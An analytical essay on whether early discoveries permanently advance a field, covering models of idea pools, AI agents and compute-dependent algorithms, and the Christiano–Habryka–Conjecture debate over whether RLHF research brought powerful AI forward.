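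Their 2023 model describes a company looking for a drug that binds to a certain protein. The candidates are all the combinations of a set of molecular elements. A predictive model ranks them by their chance of working, and the company tests them in order until one works or the next isn't worth the cost of a test. Suppose a test costs 5% of what a success would earn. If the ranked chances are 20%, 10%, 6% and then less than 5%, the company runs at most three tests and finds a drug 32% of the time. If a better predictor puts the chances at 36%, 6% and then less than 5%, it runs at most two tests and succeeds 40% of the time.

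The first drug takes the whole prize, so an early success ends the search. The company skips the remaining tests and leaves the other molecules that would have worked undiscovered, so it never comes close to emptying the pool. Better prediction doesn't add molecules to the space, but it can make a search succeed that would have failed, giving the field a drug it would otherwise have lacked.

Agrawal and colleagues also extend the model to allow for exploration, in which scientists test candidates that are unlikely to work because the results will improve later predictions. An early candidate could be worth a lot even if it was a poor drug, since the data would help with other searches. Agrawal and colleagues expect testing to become the bottleneck as prediction improves. If it does, early predictions will bring results forward only as fast as laboratories can check them.

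### Fields that close and reopen

*Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space*, by the economist Ola Olsson (2000), treats ideas as points in a space. In this theory, researchers create new ideas by blending old ones, and each new idea lies somewhere between the ideas it came from. If they start with three ideas at the corners of a triangle, repeated blending can reach every point inside the triangle but none outside it. Once they have filled the triangle, the pool of new ideas is exhausted, and only a paradigm shift can reopen the field.

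Suppose the triangle's corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An early idea at (0.3, 0.3) lies inside the triangle, so researchers would have reached it by blending, and it doesn't change the boundary. An early idea at (1, 1) turns the triangle into a square with twice the area. Whether an early idea raises the ceiling depends on where it lies, not on how clever or useful it was at the time.

Researchers may also stop before the triangle is full. Olsson and Frey (2001) add that the cost of combining ideas rises with the distance between them, that combining close ideas is most profitable, and that some combinations are socially unacceptable. Companies would therefore fill the area around existing ideas first and might never try the distant pairs. An early idea halfway between two distant ones could then have a lasting effect, even though it lies inside the triangle.

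The timing of paradigm shifts may depend on how quickly existing opportunities run out. *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (Olsson, 2001) argues that drastic innovations are costly and risky, so entrepreneurs attempt them only when small improvements have nearly exhausted the current opportunities and profits have fallen towards zero. If so, an early small improvement would bring the next breakthrough forward slightly by using up those opportunities sooner. In a pool of 100 ideas that each wait five years, if entrepreneurs turn to breakthroughs once 90 are gone, one early find makes them turn 18 days sooner, and each later wave also starts 18 days sooner. Olsson reports some empirical support for the link between weak growth and drastic innovation.

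An early breakthrough has a much larger effect. In the refill model with m at 0.8, if one of the first 100 ideas opens up ten others instead of the usual 0.8 and a laboratory finds it at the start, the lead grows from one idea to about seven over the first decade, then fades to 0.2 after a century. The date shift grows from 18 days to about seven months and stays there. The ceiling rises only if nobody else would have found the breakthrough, and then by 51 ideas, or about a tenth of the total.

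Premise 2 is also harder to defend for breakthroughs than for small improvements. In Olsson's *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005), opportunity runs out in the short run and renews itself in the long run, partly through radical innovations that people aim for and partly through accidental discoveries. More researchers bring more frequent paradigm shifts in the long run, which suggests that a well-staffed field will find most of its breakthroughs sooner or later. But a field with a different history might miss the accidental ones. The rising ceilings that Lu and colleagues fitted to computer science papers resemble Olsson's pattern, although they measure topics, not abilities.

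### Why the refill number is hard to measure

A fixed pool of 500 ideas, each with a 4% chance a year of being found, produces on average exactly the same curve of discoveries as a pool that starts with 100 ideas, gains an average of 0.8 new ideas per discovery and gives each idea a 20% chance a year. Average discovery counts therefore can't distinguish the two. But finding an idea that nobody else would have found raises the ceiling by one in the fixed pool and by an average of five in the refilling one.

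Even a good estimate of m would leave the ceiling very uncertain. Starting from 100 ideas, the total is 500 if m is 0.8, 1,000 if it is 0.9 and 10,000 if it is 0.99. If m is 1, there is no ceiling. With constant effort and c at 0.2, discoveries in a field with m at 0.99 fall by 0.2% a year, which is far too small a decline to notice in real data.

The limited evidence points both ways. In the refill model with constant effort, a field finds more each year as its knowledge grows if m is above 1, and less if m is below 1. Klüppel and Knott found that more knowledge went with more new knowledge in US companies, which on its face favours an m above 1. But the same pattern would appear if knowledge helped researchers find existing ideas faster, raising c without changing m. The yearly decline in research productivity that remained in their data is also hard to reconcile with a pool that refills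 faster than researchers empty it.

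## Pools that widen with better tools and more computing power

The last section described how a field's discoveries can give it new ideas to look for. A pool can also widen for reasons unrelated to what the field has found. In 1610 Galileo saw four moons of Jupiter through his telescope, and he could have searched with it for the rest of his life without finding a fifth. Astronomers now know of more than 90, mainly because they have better instruments. At any given time they could find only a finite number of moons, and finding one did not help them see the next.

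An early find in such a pool may not affect later ones at all. If a field has already found everything its instruments can show, its next discovery has to wait until somebody builds a better instrument. An outside factor then sets the timing, as premise 4 requires. If the field still has plenty to find with the instruments it has, the rate of discovery depends on researchers' time, and an early find can make others happen sooner. AI research has two such instruments: the AI agents that search for improvements and the computing power that researchers use to test and train models.

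### What AI agents can reach

In the apple-picking model that Cunningham and Shetty published in April 2026, people can reach every idea on the tree and agents can reach only the lower ones. Let h be the share of ideas within an agent's reach, and let one unit of effort be enough to find about 63% of the ideas that the searcher can reach. Then

share still unfound = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

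The first term covers the low ideas, which both people and agents look for, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the ideas.

| Human effort | Agent effort | Share still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 24% |
| 1 | 3 | 16% |

Agents make a large difference at first, but doubling their effort from 3 to 6 yields only another 2% of the ideas. Doubling human effort yields another 10%, because people can still find the ideas the agents can't.

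Both terms contain e^(−human effort), so a given amount of agent effort multiplies whatever people have left unfound by the same factor at any stage of the field. That factor can't fall below 1 − h, which is 0.4 here, so agents can replace at most 0.92 units of human effort. If people put in 0.1 units a year, the first three units of agent effort save them about 8.4 years of work. The next three save another eight months, and the total saving can't exceed about nine years, however many agents there are. People would take 46 years to find 99% of the ideas alone and 37 with the agents' help. The ceiling is the same either way, since people could have reached every idea themselves.

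Finding an idea early matters less if the idea is easy to find. If somebody finds such an idea a year before the release of an agent that would have found it at once, the field is ahead by that idea for only that year. An idea too hard for agents to find keeps whatever effect it would have had in a field without agents.

Cunningham and Shetty also calculate that a laboratory should spend its budget on agents first, because they are cheaper, and switch to people when a dollar spent on either would find the same number of ideas. If agents find the ideas within their reach ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and h is 0.6, the laboratory should switch when about 7% of those ideas remain unfound.

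It is not clear how much real agents can improve algorithms. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a professional does in a week, and in another by about as much as a professional does in a month. They are more confident that gains from repeated runs don't add together, so running the same agent twice doesn't give two weeks of work.

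### A jump with each generation

In most models of AI-assisted research, AI either speeds up human researchers or replaces them, and in both cases progress accelerates and stays faster. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, each new generation of agents gives the field a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace people can sustain.

In the example, a new generation that can reach 70% of the ideas instead of 60% saves people up to 2.9 more years. Going from 70% to 80% saves another 4.1 years, and going from 80% to 90% saves another 6.9. The savings grow because each additional tenth is a larger share of the ideas people would otherwise have to find alone.

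In an example from outside AI research, Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that about six hundred remained. Tao expected a few more to be solved with the next big advance in the models.

Real progress would be smoother than this staircase because companies release AI models often and keep improving the software around them. AI also helps people with their own work, and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. The model leaves out both effects.

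The model also needs two numbers to describe how far a field has come, the share of low ideas found and the share of high ones, while Jones's growth equation uses one. Two fields can have found equally many ideas and still gain very different amounts from a new agent, because in one of them people have already found the low ideas. Cunningham and Shetty note that an agent set to work on an untouched program would improve it quickly and then stall well short of the human record. An agent that started from the record would add less but reach a higher level.

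### When finds lengthen the agents' reach

If the agents are improving AI itself, the ideas they find can make the next generation of agents better. Cunningham and Shetty cover this case in a second version of the model. Each period is one generation of AI models, and the agents find every idea within their reach. Once the total number of ideas found so far passes a minimum, the next generation's reach grows in proportion to that total.

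Let d be how densely the ideas hang just above the agents' present reach, and k how much each find adds to the next generation's reach. If one generation reaches 0.1 further up the tree than the last, it finds 0.1 × d new ideas, and these extend the next generation's reach by 0.1 × d × k. Progress sustains itself without people if

d × k > 1

If d × k is 0.5, the next gains in reach are 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the agents stop after gaining 0.2 in all. If d × k is 1.2, the gains grow, and after six generations they add up to about 1, the whole height that people can reach. d × k works like the refill number m, except that a find brings existing ideas within reach instead of creating new ones.

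The condition can hold at one height and fail at another. If ideas are dense near the ground and sparse above, agents could improve themselves for several generations and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty state the condition for agents working alone. If people have already found half of the ideas higher up, each extension of the agents' reach turns up only half as many new ones, so d × k has to exceed 2.

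The density probably also varies between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, is hard for agents to improve because each test takes a long time and costs a lot. They expect agents to do better at finding ways to get more out of a finished model, where each test costs little. They call the second version a proof of concept and don't estimate d or k.

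In this version, an early idea can have an effect that outlasts its lead. Suppose a person finds a high idea one generation early, which gives the next agents a slightly longer reach. From the point when the field would have found the idea anyway, the gap in reach between the histories with and without the early discovery is multiplied by d × k every generation. If d × k is 0.5, the gap halves each generation and soon vanishes, but if it is 1.2, the gap keeps growing.

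The ceiling could also move. In the model, agents may be able to find ideas that people alone could not, which would enlarge the pool. A single early idea would change the final ceiling only if the field would otherwise never have built such agents.

### Ideas that need scale

More computing power can widen a pool of ideas even if nobody gets better at searching it, because some ideas help little until models are large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to measure this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

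They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent. They tested optimisers, activation functions, ways of encoding the position of words, ways of keeping the network's internal signals in range, and learning-rate schedules. Each modern component cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by less than a factor of four, and most cut it by much less.

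Then they restored four older components at once. If the separate effects had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.4 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.3 times as efficient. Their explanation is that modern components suit one another, so a single old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original one. Combining the separate gains from each idea therefore overstates the field's total gain.

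Next, they trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. To match the loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power. To match a transformer trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times as much. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29 instead, so the gap still grows with scale. The gaps between two optimisers and between the older and the modern transformer hardly changed with scale.

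The first version of the paper extends these trends to the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 2 × 10²³ operations. It estimates a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the rebalancing of model size against data contributes a factor of nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else.

These large numbers are much less certain than the small ones, because the experiments were roughly a million times smaller than the runs these numbers represent. If each tenfold rise in computing power doubles the transformer's advantage, a gap of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations becomes about 1,600 at 10²³. If each tenfold rise multiplies the advantage by 2.5, the gap becomes about 9,600. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little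 time on scaling up LSTMs.

More computing power can also make a field seem to be finding new ideas when it isn't. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern transformer each year with more computing power. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the steady progress in the published estimates may therefore be the growing benefit of one idea from 2017, the transformer.

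### When an idea arrives late

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes the pool of ideas as a series of smaller pools that open as computing power grows. Researchers explore each one after it opens, and more of them can afford to do so over time.

In a fixed pool, an idea that triples efficiency today would also triple it if somebody found it in two years. If the idea's advantage grows with scale, finding it in two years might instead bring a hundredfold gain. A field that finds the idea late still catches up completely, because the gain depends on the computing power available at the time, not on how long anyone has had the idea.

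An undiscovered idea also becomes harder to miss as computing power grows. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM 100-fold, rather than the 1,000-fold of a good one, and no researcher would overlook that gain. This supports premise 2 for such ideas, because others become more likely to find them. At small scale, the same idea is easy to dismiss. Gundlach and colleagues even allow for methods that make small models worse and large models better, which nobody could discover until they had enough computing power.

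More computing power can also remove ideas from the pool. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps when computing power is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. Such an early idea would stop helping as computing power grew, even if nobody found a replacement.

### When computing power sets the dates

Suppose that every tenfold rise in computing power adds ten new ideas to the pool, that researchers find all ten within six months, and that computing power rises tenfold every two years. That growth rate is not far from the real one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year, which is tenfold in about 19 months.

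If the field crosses thresholds at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2030, it finds ten ideas in the first half of each of those years and none in between. If an idea due at the end of June 2026 arrives at the end of March instead, the field is ahead by one idea for three months. By July it has the same ten ideas it would have had anyway, and it still can't start finding the next ten until January 2028. If computing power stops growing after 2030, the field reaches the plateau in the middle of that year either way.

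An improvement in efficiency might be an exception, because it lets the field do more with the same chips. If computing power rises tenfold every two years and efficiency counts towards the threshold just as extra chips would, an idea that doubles efficiency lets the field reach the threshold 7.2 months sooner.

If others would have found the idea three months later, the field will have it long before January 2028 either way and will cross the threshold on the same date. If others would have found it only in the middle of 2028, the early idea lets the field cross the threshold around the end of May 2027 instead of in January 2028, and find the next ten ideas seven months sooner. By the 2030 threshold the field has the doubling either way, so that date doesn't change.

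The early idea brings a threshold forward only if the field would otherwise have reached that threshold without it. Most improvements also fall far short of doubling efficiency. A 4% gain would bring the threshold forward by about 12 days.

All this assumes that researchers finish each batch before the next one opens. If they find only four ideas a year, they find eight of the ten in the two years between thresholds, and the backlog grows by two each time. A lucky find that saves three months of searching then brings every later idea forward by three months for as long as the backlog lasts. More computing power makes new ideas available in both cases, but it determines when they are found only if researchers have already finished the earlier batches.

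An early idea could also move the thresholds by changing how fast computing power grows, for instance by leading to a product that attracts investment. The example leaves this out by fixing the growth rate in advance.

### Whether researchers are waiting for computing power

Whether saved research time makes advances arrive sooner depends on how easily more researchers can make up for less computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, adding more of one input doesn't help without more of the other. Above 1, research can keep expanding even if only one of them grows.

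Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.6, which means the companies could replace one with the other quite easily.

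But the experiments AI researchers need have also grown, because results from a small model may not hold for a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.1. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose people and computing power count equally, and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same. Research output rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.6, and doesn't rise at all if it is zero. With an elasticity of zero, an early idea that saved researchers some time would do little for the field, but one that let them skip some large experiments would still help.

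Both estimates may be unreliable, especially the second. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also means that the second calculation explains research computing power largely with the training figure used to derive it, so a result near zero is not very surprising. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

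Researchers can get around a shortage of computing power if small experiments predict large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company that can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. This doesn't work for scale-dependent ideas. A company testing a transformer at 10¹⁵ operations would have seen a sixfold advantage, with no way of knowing how much that advantage would grow.

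### Whether ideas run out at a fixed scale

If new ideas keep appearing because computing power grows, a field that stays at one scale should start to run out of them. The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial test of this, because its entrants all train a model to the same quality.

Progress in the speedrun has slowed. The time fell from 45 minutes to 7.2 in the six months to November 2024, halving about every two months, and then to 1.4 minutes by April 2026, halving about every seven months. Some known techniques brought large gains. According to Cunningham and Shetty, combining two of them made training 32% faster in one record, and a faster way of computing attention, the central operation in a transformer, made it 30% faster in another.

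That slowdown fits a pool that is running low, but it also fits Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find without ever running out. Many records came from importing techniques that other projects had already worked out. Entrants can use these up quickly, so part of the slowdown may only mean that fewer are left to import. The competition also can't reveal ideas that work only at large scale, because its runs get shorter with every record.

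Karpathy's experiment shows that a program can still have room for easy improvements after an expert has worked on it. His agent had one chip and about five minutes for each training run. It kept 20 changes that Karpathy had not found by hand, worth about half a percent each on average. Most adjusted existing settings, and some changed the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a run. A lucky seed would not help anyone else, so the true gain may be a little below the 11% he reported.

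Agents have also found larger gains in programs that experts had tuned. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, achieved a 23% speedup on an important kernel used to train Google's models. Another system's version of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, beat the best human version by more than 15%.

#### Evidence from larger training runs

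Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared public methods from 2019 to 2025 while holding computing power fixed. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe.

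The two gains seem to overlap, as the components of the transformer did in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han regard the gains as mostly independent, but independent gains would multiply to 44-fold over the six years. They report a gain of 1.57-fold a year for the newest recipe and the newest text together, which is only about 15-fold over the same period.

Most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web. Patel and Han call this the "consumption of a finite stock", because people can filter a fixed collection of text only so well. This is a better reason to expect a ceiling than a slowing record, since it identifies what runs out. But it applies only to better selection from existing text. Laboratories also buy new data from experts and have models write more, and Patel and Han tested neither. They also think filtering may matter less for large models,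 which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

Their yearly gain is about half the threefold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use. Patel and Han suggest that the lower figure comes from work at too small a scale to show many of the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most measured software progress might come from better data, and much of it from a few scale-dependent changes, with less coming from a steady supply of new algorithms.

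Forethought recalculated the estimates in Gundlach's first version with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. The gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the time efficiency takes to double rises from about seven months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the transformer, so on these figures the field found very little else that helped at that scale in eight years.

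The speedrun suggests there was more to find. Its entrants made training 32 times as fast in under two years, at a small scale and while still using the transformer architecture. The two results measure different things, since the speedrun counts time and so includes gains from using the chips better. But Gundlach and colleagues also tested only well-known methods, mostly ones that large models had adopted. Small models may benefit from many tricks that nobody looked for before the competition.

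It is also somewhat unclear which ideas depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, as a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites two other papers, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates conflict, but both papers find that the gain grows with computing power. If so, even less of the past progress would have happened at a fixed scale.

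Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on scale, limiting the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than people have assumed, and governments would have less need to restrict research on algorithms as well. It also concludes that letting computing power grow while trying to prevent the discovery of new algorithms would probably fail, because each increase in computing power makes the missing ideas more obvious.

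Forethought is less sure how many ideas researchers would find if computing power stopped growing at a much higher level than today's. Past progress at a fixed scale was slow, which suggests that it would be slow there too. But that record covers only the pools that have opened so far. If computing power stopped at 10³² operations per training run, researchers could work through ideas that nobody can test at 10²⁷, and there might be far more or far fewer of these than in earlier pools.

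## The argument over early work on RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it was a necessary first step towards AI systems that do what people want. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. By January 2023, some safety researchers believed that RLHF had made language models profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano defended his work that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

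Christiano thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time. More people would have had a reason to develop it as language models became more valuable, so his team mainly changed the date, which is premise 2. He also expected that a field without RLHF would have moved more slowly for a while and then caught up in a rush. This is a weaker form of premise 4, since he thought most but not all of the date shift would disappear. His critics doubted premise 4 more than he did, and much of the argument was about how many days or weeks had been lost because of RLHF.

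### A few days

In a footnote he added long after the post came out, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

The two figures are consistent. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and left at the start of 2021, so he was there for roughly three and a half years, or 1,280 days. A speed-up of 0.3% over that time amounts to about four days. The guess about rank is plausible too, since a hundred people who each sped up progress by 0.3% would account for about 30% of it.

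Conjecture objected to this kind of reasoning because small effects add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. A hundred researchers who each brought powerful AI forward by four days would together bring it forward by more than a year. Christiano argues in his post that the total should still be modest, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up.

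If an early idea mainly saves research effort, the shift also shrinks as the field grows. With research effort roughly tripling every year, work that took the whole field four days in 2020 would take it about three and a half hours in 2023. In that case, "a few days" overestimates the direct effect. RLHF could still have had a much larger indirect effect if ChatGPT attracted money and rivals that would otherwise have stayed away.

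### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, made this case in a reply. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success.

Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. ChatGPT was easy to use and aimed at the public instead of software developers, and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI would have got a very similar result by using supervised learning to train the model to imitate examples of good conversations.

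Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough test of how much RLHF helped. According to comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But the older model had also learned from people's ratings, and one participant counted its training as a kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human feedback, and doesn't show how good a chatbot would have been if nobody had worked on human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, such as the pre-training text.

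Habryka thought a better test was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on the writer Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, he took it as an example of what a company gets from the next-best method, and he thought it was not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

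A single case in which the training method is a guess is weak evidence, but Habryka's general point is good. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers, especially to users trying to provoke it, and average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to those. RLHF may have made ChatGPT only modestly more impressive while mattering a lot for whether OpenAI could offer it to everyone.

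### Whether others would have done it

Habryka also doubted premise 2. He wrote that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up its own way of training models with RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

There was at least one other system, Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind, which *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Habryka had asked for RLHF teams that Christiano had not influenced, and Sparrow is not a clean example. Geoffrey Irving, who started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models, had moved to DeepMind.

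Conjecture gave a more general reason for doubt. Competition leads to the quick discovery of obvious ideas only when many well-informed people are looking for them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of AI, and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one group may therefore go unused for years.

Companies adopted RLHF quickly after ChatGPT succeeded. By October 2023, according to Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, even companies that had been sceptical, such as Cohere, were trying hard to hire engineers for it. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* calls it the industry's default method, used for GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama-2. This shows that companies wanted RLHF once they had seen it work, but not when they would have developed it without that example.

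Christiano always thought that RLHF would be developed. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 did so well, and Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

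Christiano thought that if people had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Premise 2 would then be false for RLHF specifically, but somebody would still have turned language models into useful assistants, and the field would have reached about the same level.

The early history of RLHF also suggests that the method would have become harder to overlook. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford tried it on LSTM language models, and the results did not look good enough to scale up. Christiano hoped to have a version working with language models in the first half of 2018, but the team did not complete its first project until 2019. RLHF seems to become more useful as models grow, so a company with a model as good as GPT-3 would have had a stronger reason to try it than anyone had in 2017.

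So the case is good evidence that somebody would have developed RLHF or a substitute, but much weaker evidence for any particular date. Conjecture also questioned whether the field had to be building large language models at all. Replying to comments on its post, it argued that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had settled the direction of research, and that AI could have developed around symbolic programs or many small specialised models instead. If so, RLHF was inevitable only once the field had taken that direction, and the success of RLHF may have made the field less likely to leave it.

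### Ten billion dollars

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, mainly by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was far too high. He objected that many other things had also shaped investment, including the transformer, better chips and the existence of OpenAI, and that giving each of them credit on that scale would add up to far more investment than there was to explain.

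This objection is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that if two founders would each have done nothing without the other, each founder's effect is the company's whole value, and the two effects add up to twice that. Christiano himself later noted that the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

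Habryka based his figure on total investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google spend internally. He guessed that this could vary by half from year to year and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on product success, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of it to be worth $10 billion. After reading that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate by half. Another commenter thought his total was inflated and guessed that the large companies would spend closer to $50 billion in total.

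Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Under that definition, ten billion dollars was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building general AI than most investment did, and partly because he saw some chance that the race would become much worse. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks.

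Christiano suggested a better question, which was how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought people would probably have noticed how good language models were when GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would otherwise have had the same effect, the early start added about $2.9 billion, or 0.6–1.5% of Habryka's total for the year. If progress were proportional to spending, that would bring powerful AI forward by two to five days. If nothing would have replaced ChatGPT for a full year, the figure would be 7 to 18 days.

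Progress usually grows less than proportionally with spending, which would make these figures smaller. But they depend on the assumption that the extra money made no difference after the point when GPT-4 would have attracted it anyway. Habryka was more worried about lasting effects. He expected governments to find AI harder to regulate with Microsoft and Google both committed to the race, and he thought both companies were less careful than the laboratories already in the lead. Christiano agreed that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the dates.

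### Whether a small early gain grows

Conjecture based its warning about small accelerations on an S-shaped curve of progress, which looks exponential until researchers exhaust a line of work. A graph in its post shows a small early gain growing into a wide gap.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, pointed out that the supposedly small gain in the graph brought the catastrophe forward by between a third and a half of the time remaining. The gain was therefore as much progress as everyone else would make in that time. Another commenter noticed that when the higher curve reached the dangerous level, it was about twice as high as the lower one.

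Shah also explained why compounding does not enlarge the date shift. If the level A grows exponentially at rate k, multiplying it by 1 + g moves every later date forward by

ln(1 + g)/k

however far away that date is. An exponential has no memory, in the sense that its future depends only on its present level. A field that gains a year's progress today reaches every later level exactly one year sooner.

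Conjecture replied with the example of a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion now. If that money grows at 20% a year, it becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total spending starts at $200 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra money stays at 1% of the total, and spending reaches every level about 20 days sooner. Conjecture added that the same discovery made later would leave less money at the end. Shah asked why the discovery's value should stay at $2 billion if it came later. If it is always worth 1% of spending, then two years later it is worth $2.9 billion, which grows to the same $12.4 billion by year ten.

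The same holds for the textbook S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of the level reached to the distance left, A/(K − A), grows exponentially, where K is the ceiling. An early gain therefore brings every later level forward by the same amount of time and does not change the ceiling. If a field doubles every year while far from its ceiling, a 10% gain at the start saves 50 days. A 10% gain at 90% of the ceiling saves about three and a half years, because progress is slow by then. If anything, late gains matter more than early ones on an S-curve.

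If the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached, an early gain saves only the time the field would have needed to make that gain. This holds even if progress is hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates towards infinity at a finite date, although a commenter who worked at OpenAI suggested that the time saved might then grow. Under hyperbolic growth, a given percentage gain does save more time early on, while the field is still slow.

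The date shift can keep growing only if the early advance changes something besides the level, such as how fast money flows in. That would be what Ord calls a speed-up. If ChatGPT made all later progress 1% faster, a level due in ten years would arrive 36 days sooner, and one due in 20 years would arrive 72 days sooner. Habryka's worry about a lasting race is a claim of this kind, and it is a better argument for Conjecture's position than the graph is.

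### Time now for time later

Christiano also argued that slowing progress is less useful than it appears because it builds an overhang of progress that is available but not yet taken up. If nobody had done RLHF, he thought, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He would rather the first transformative AI system came from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one, because low spending can rise quickly later. He thought these effects "claw back" most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

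In his comments under Conjecture's post, he put numbers on this. If AI looks a year more advanced now than it otherwise would, he thought a plausible guess was that powerful AI would arrive half a year sooner, because it also requires building chips, training researchers and developing products, which take time. People would lose a year before the more advanced systems arrive but gain half a year between those systems and powerful AI. The loss and gain are equal if a later year is worth twice as much as an earlier one.

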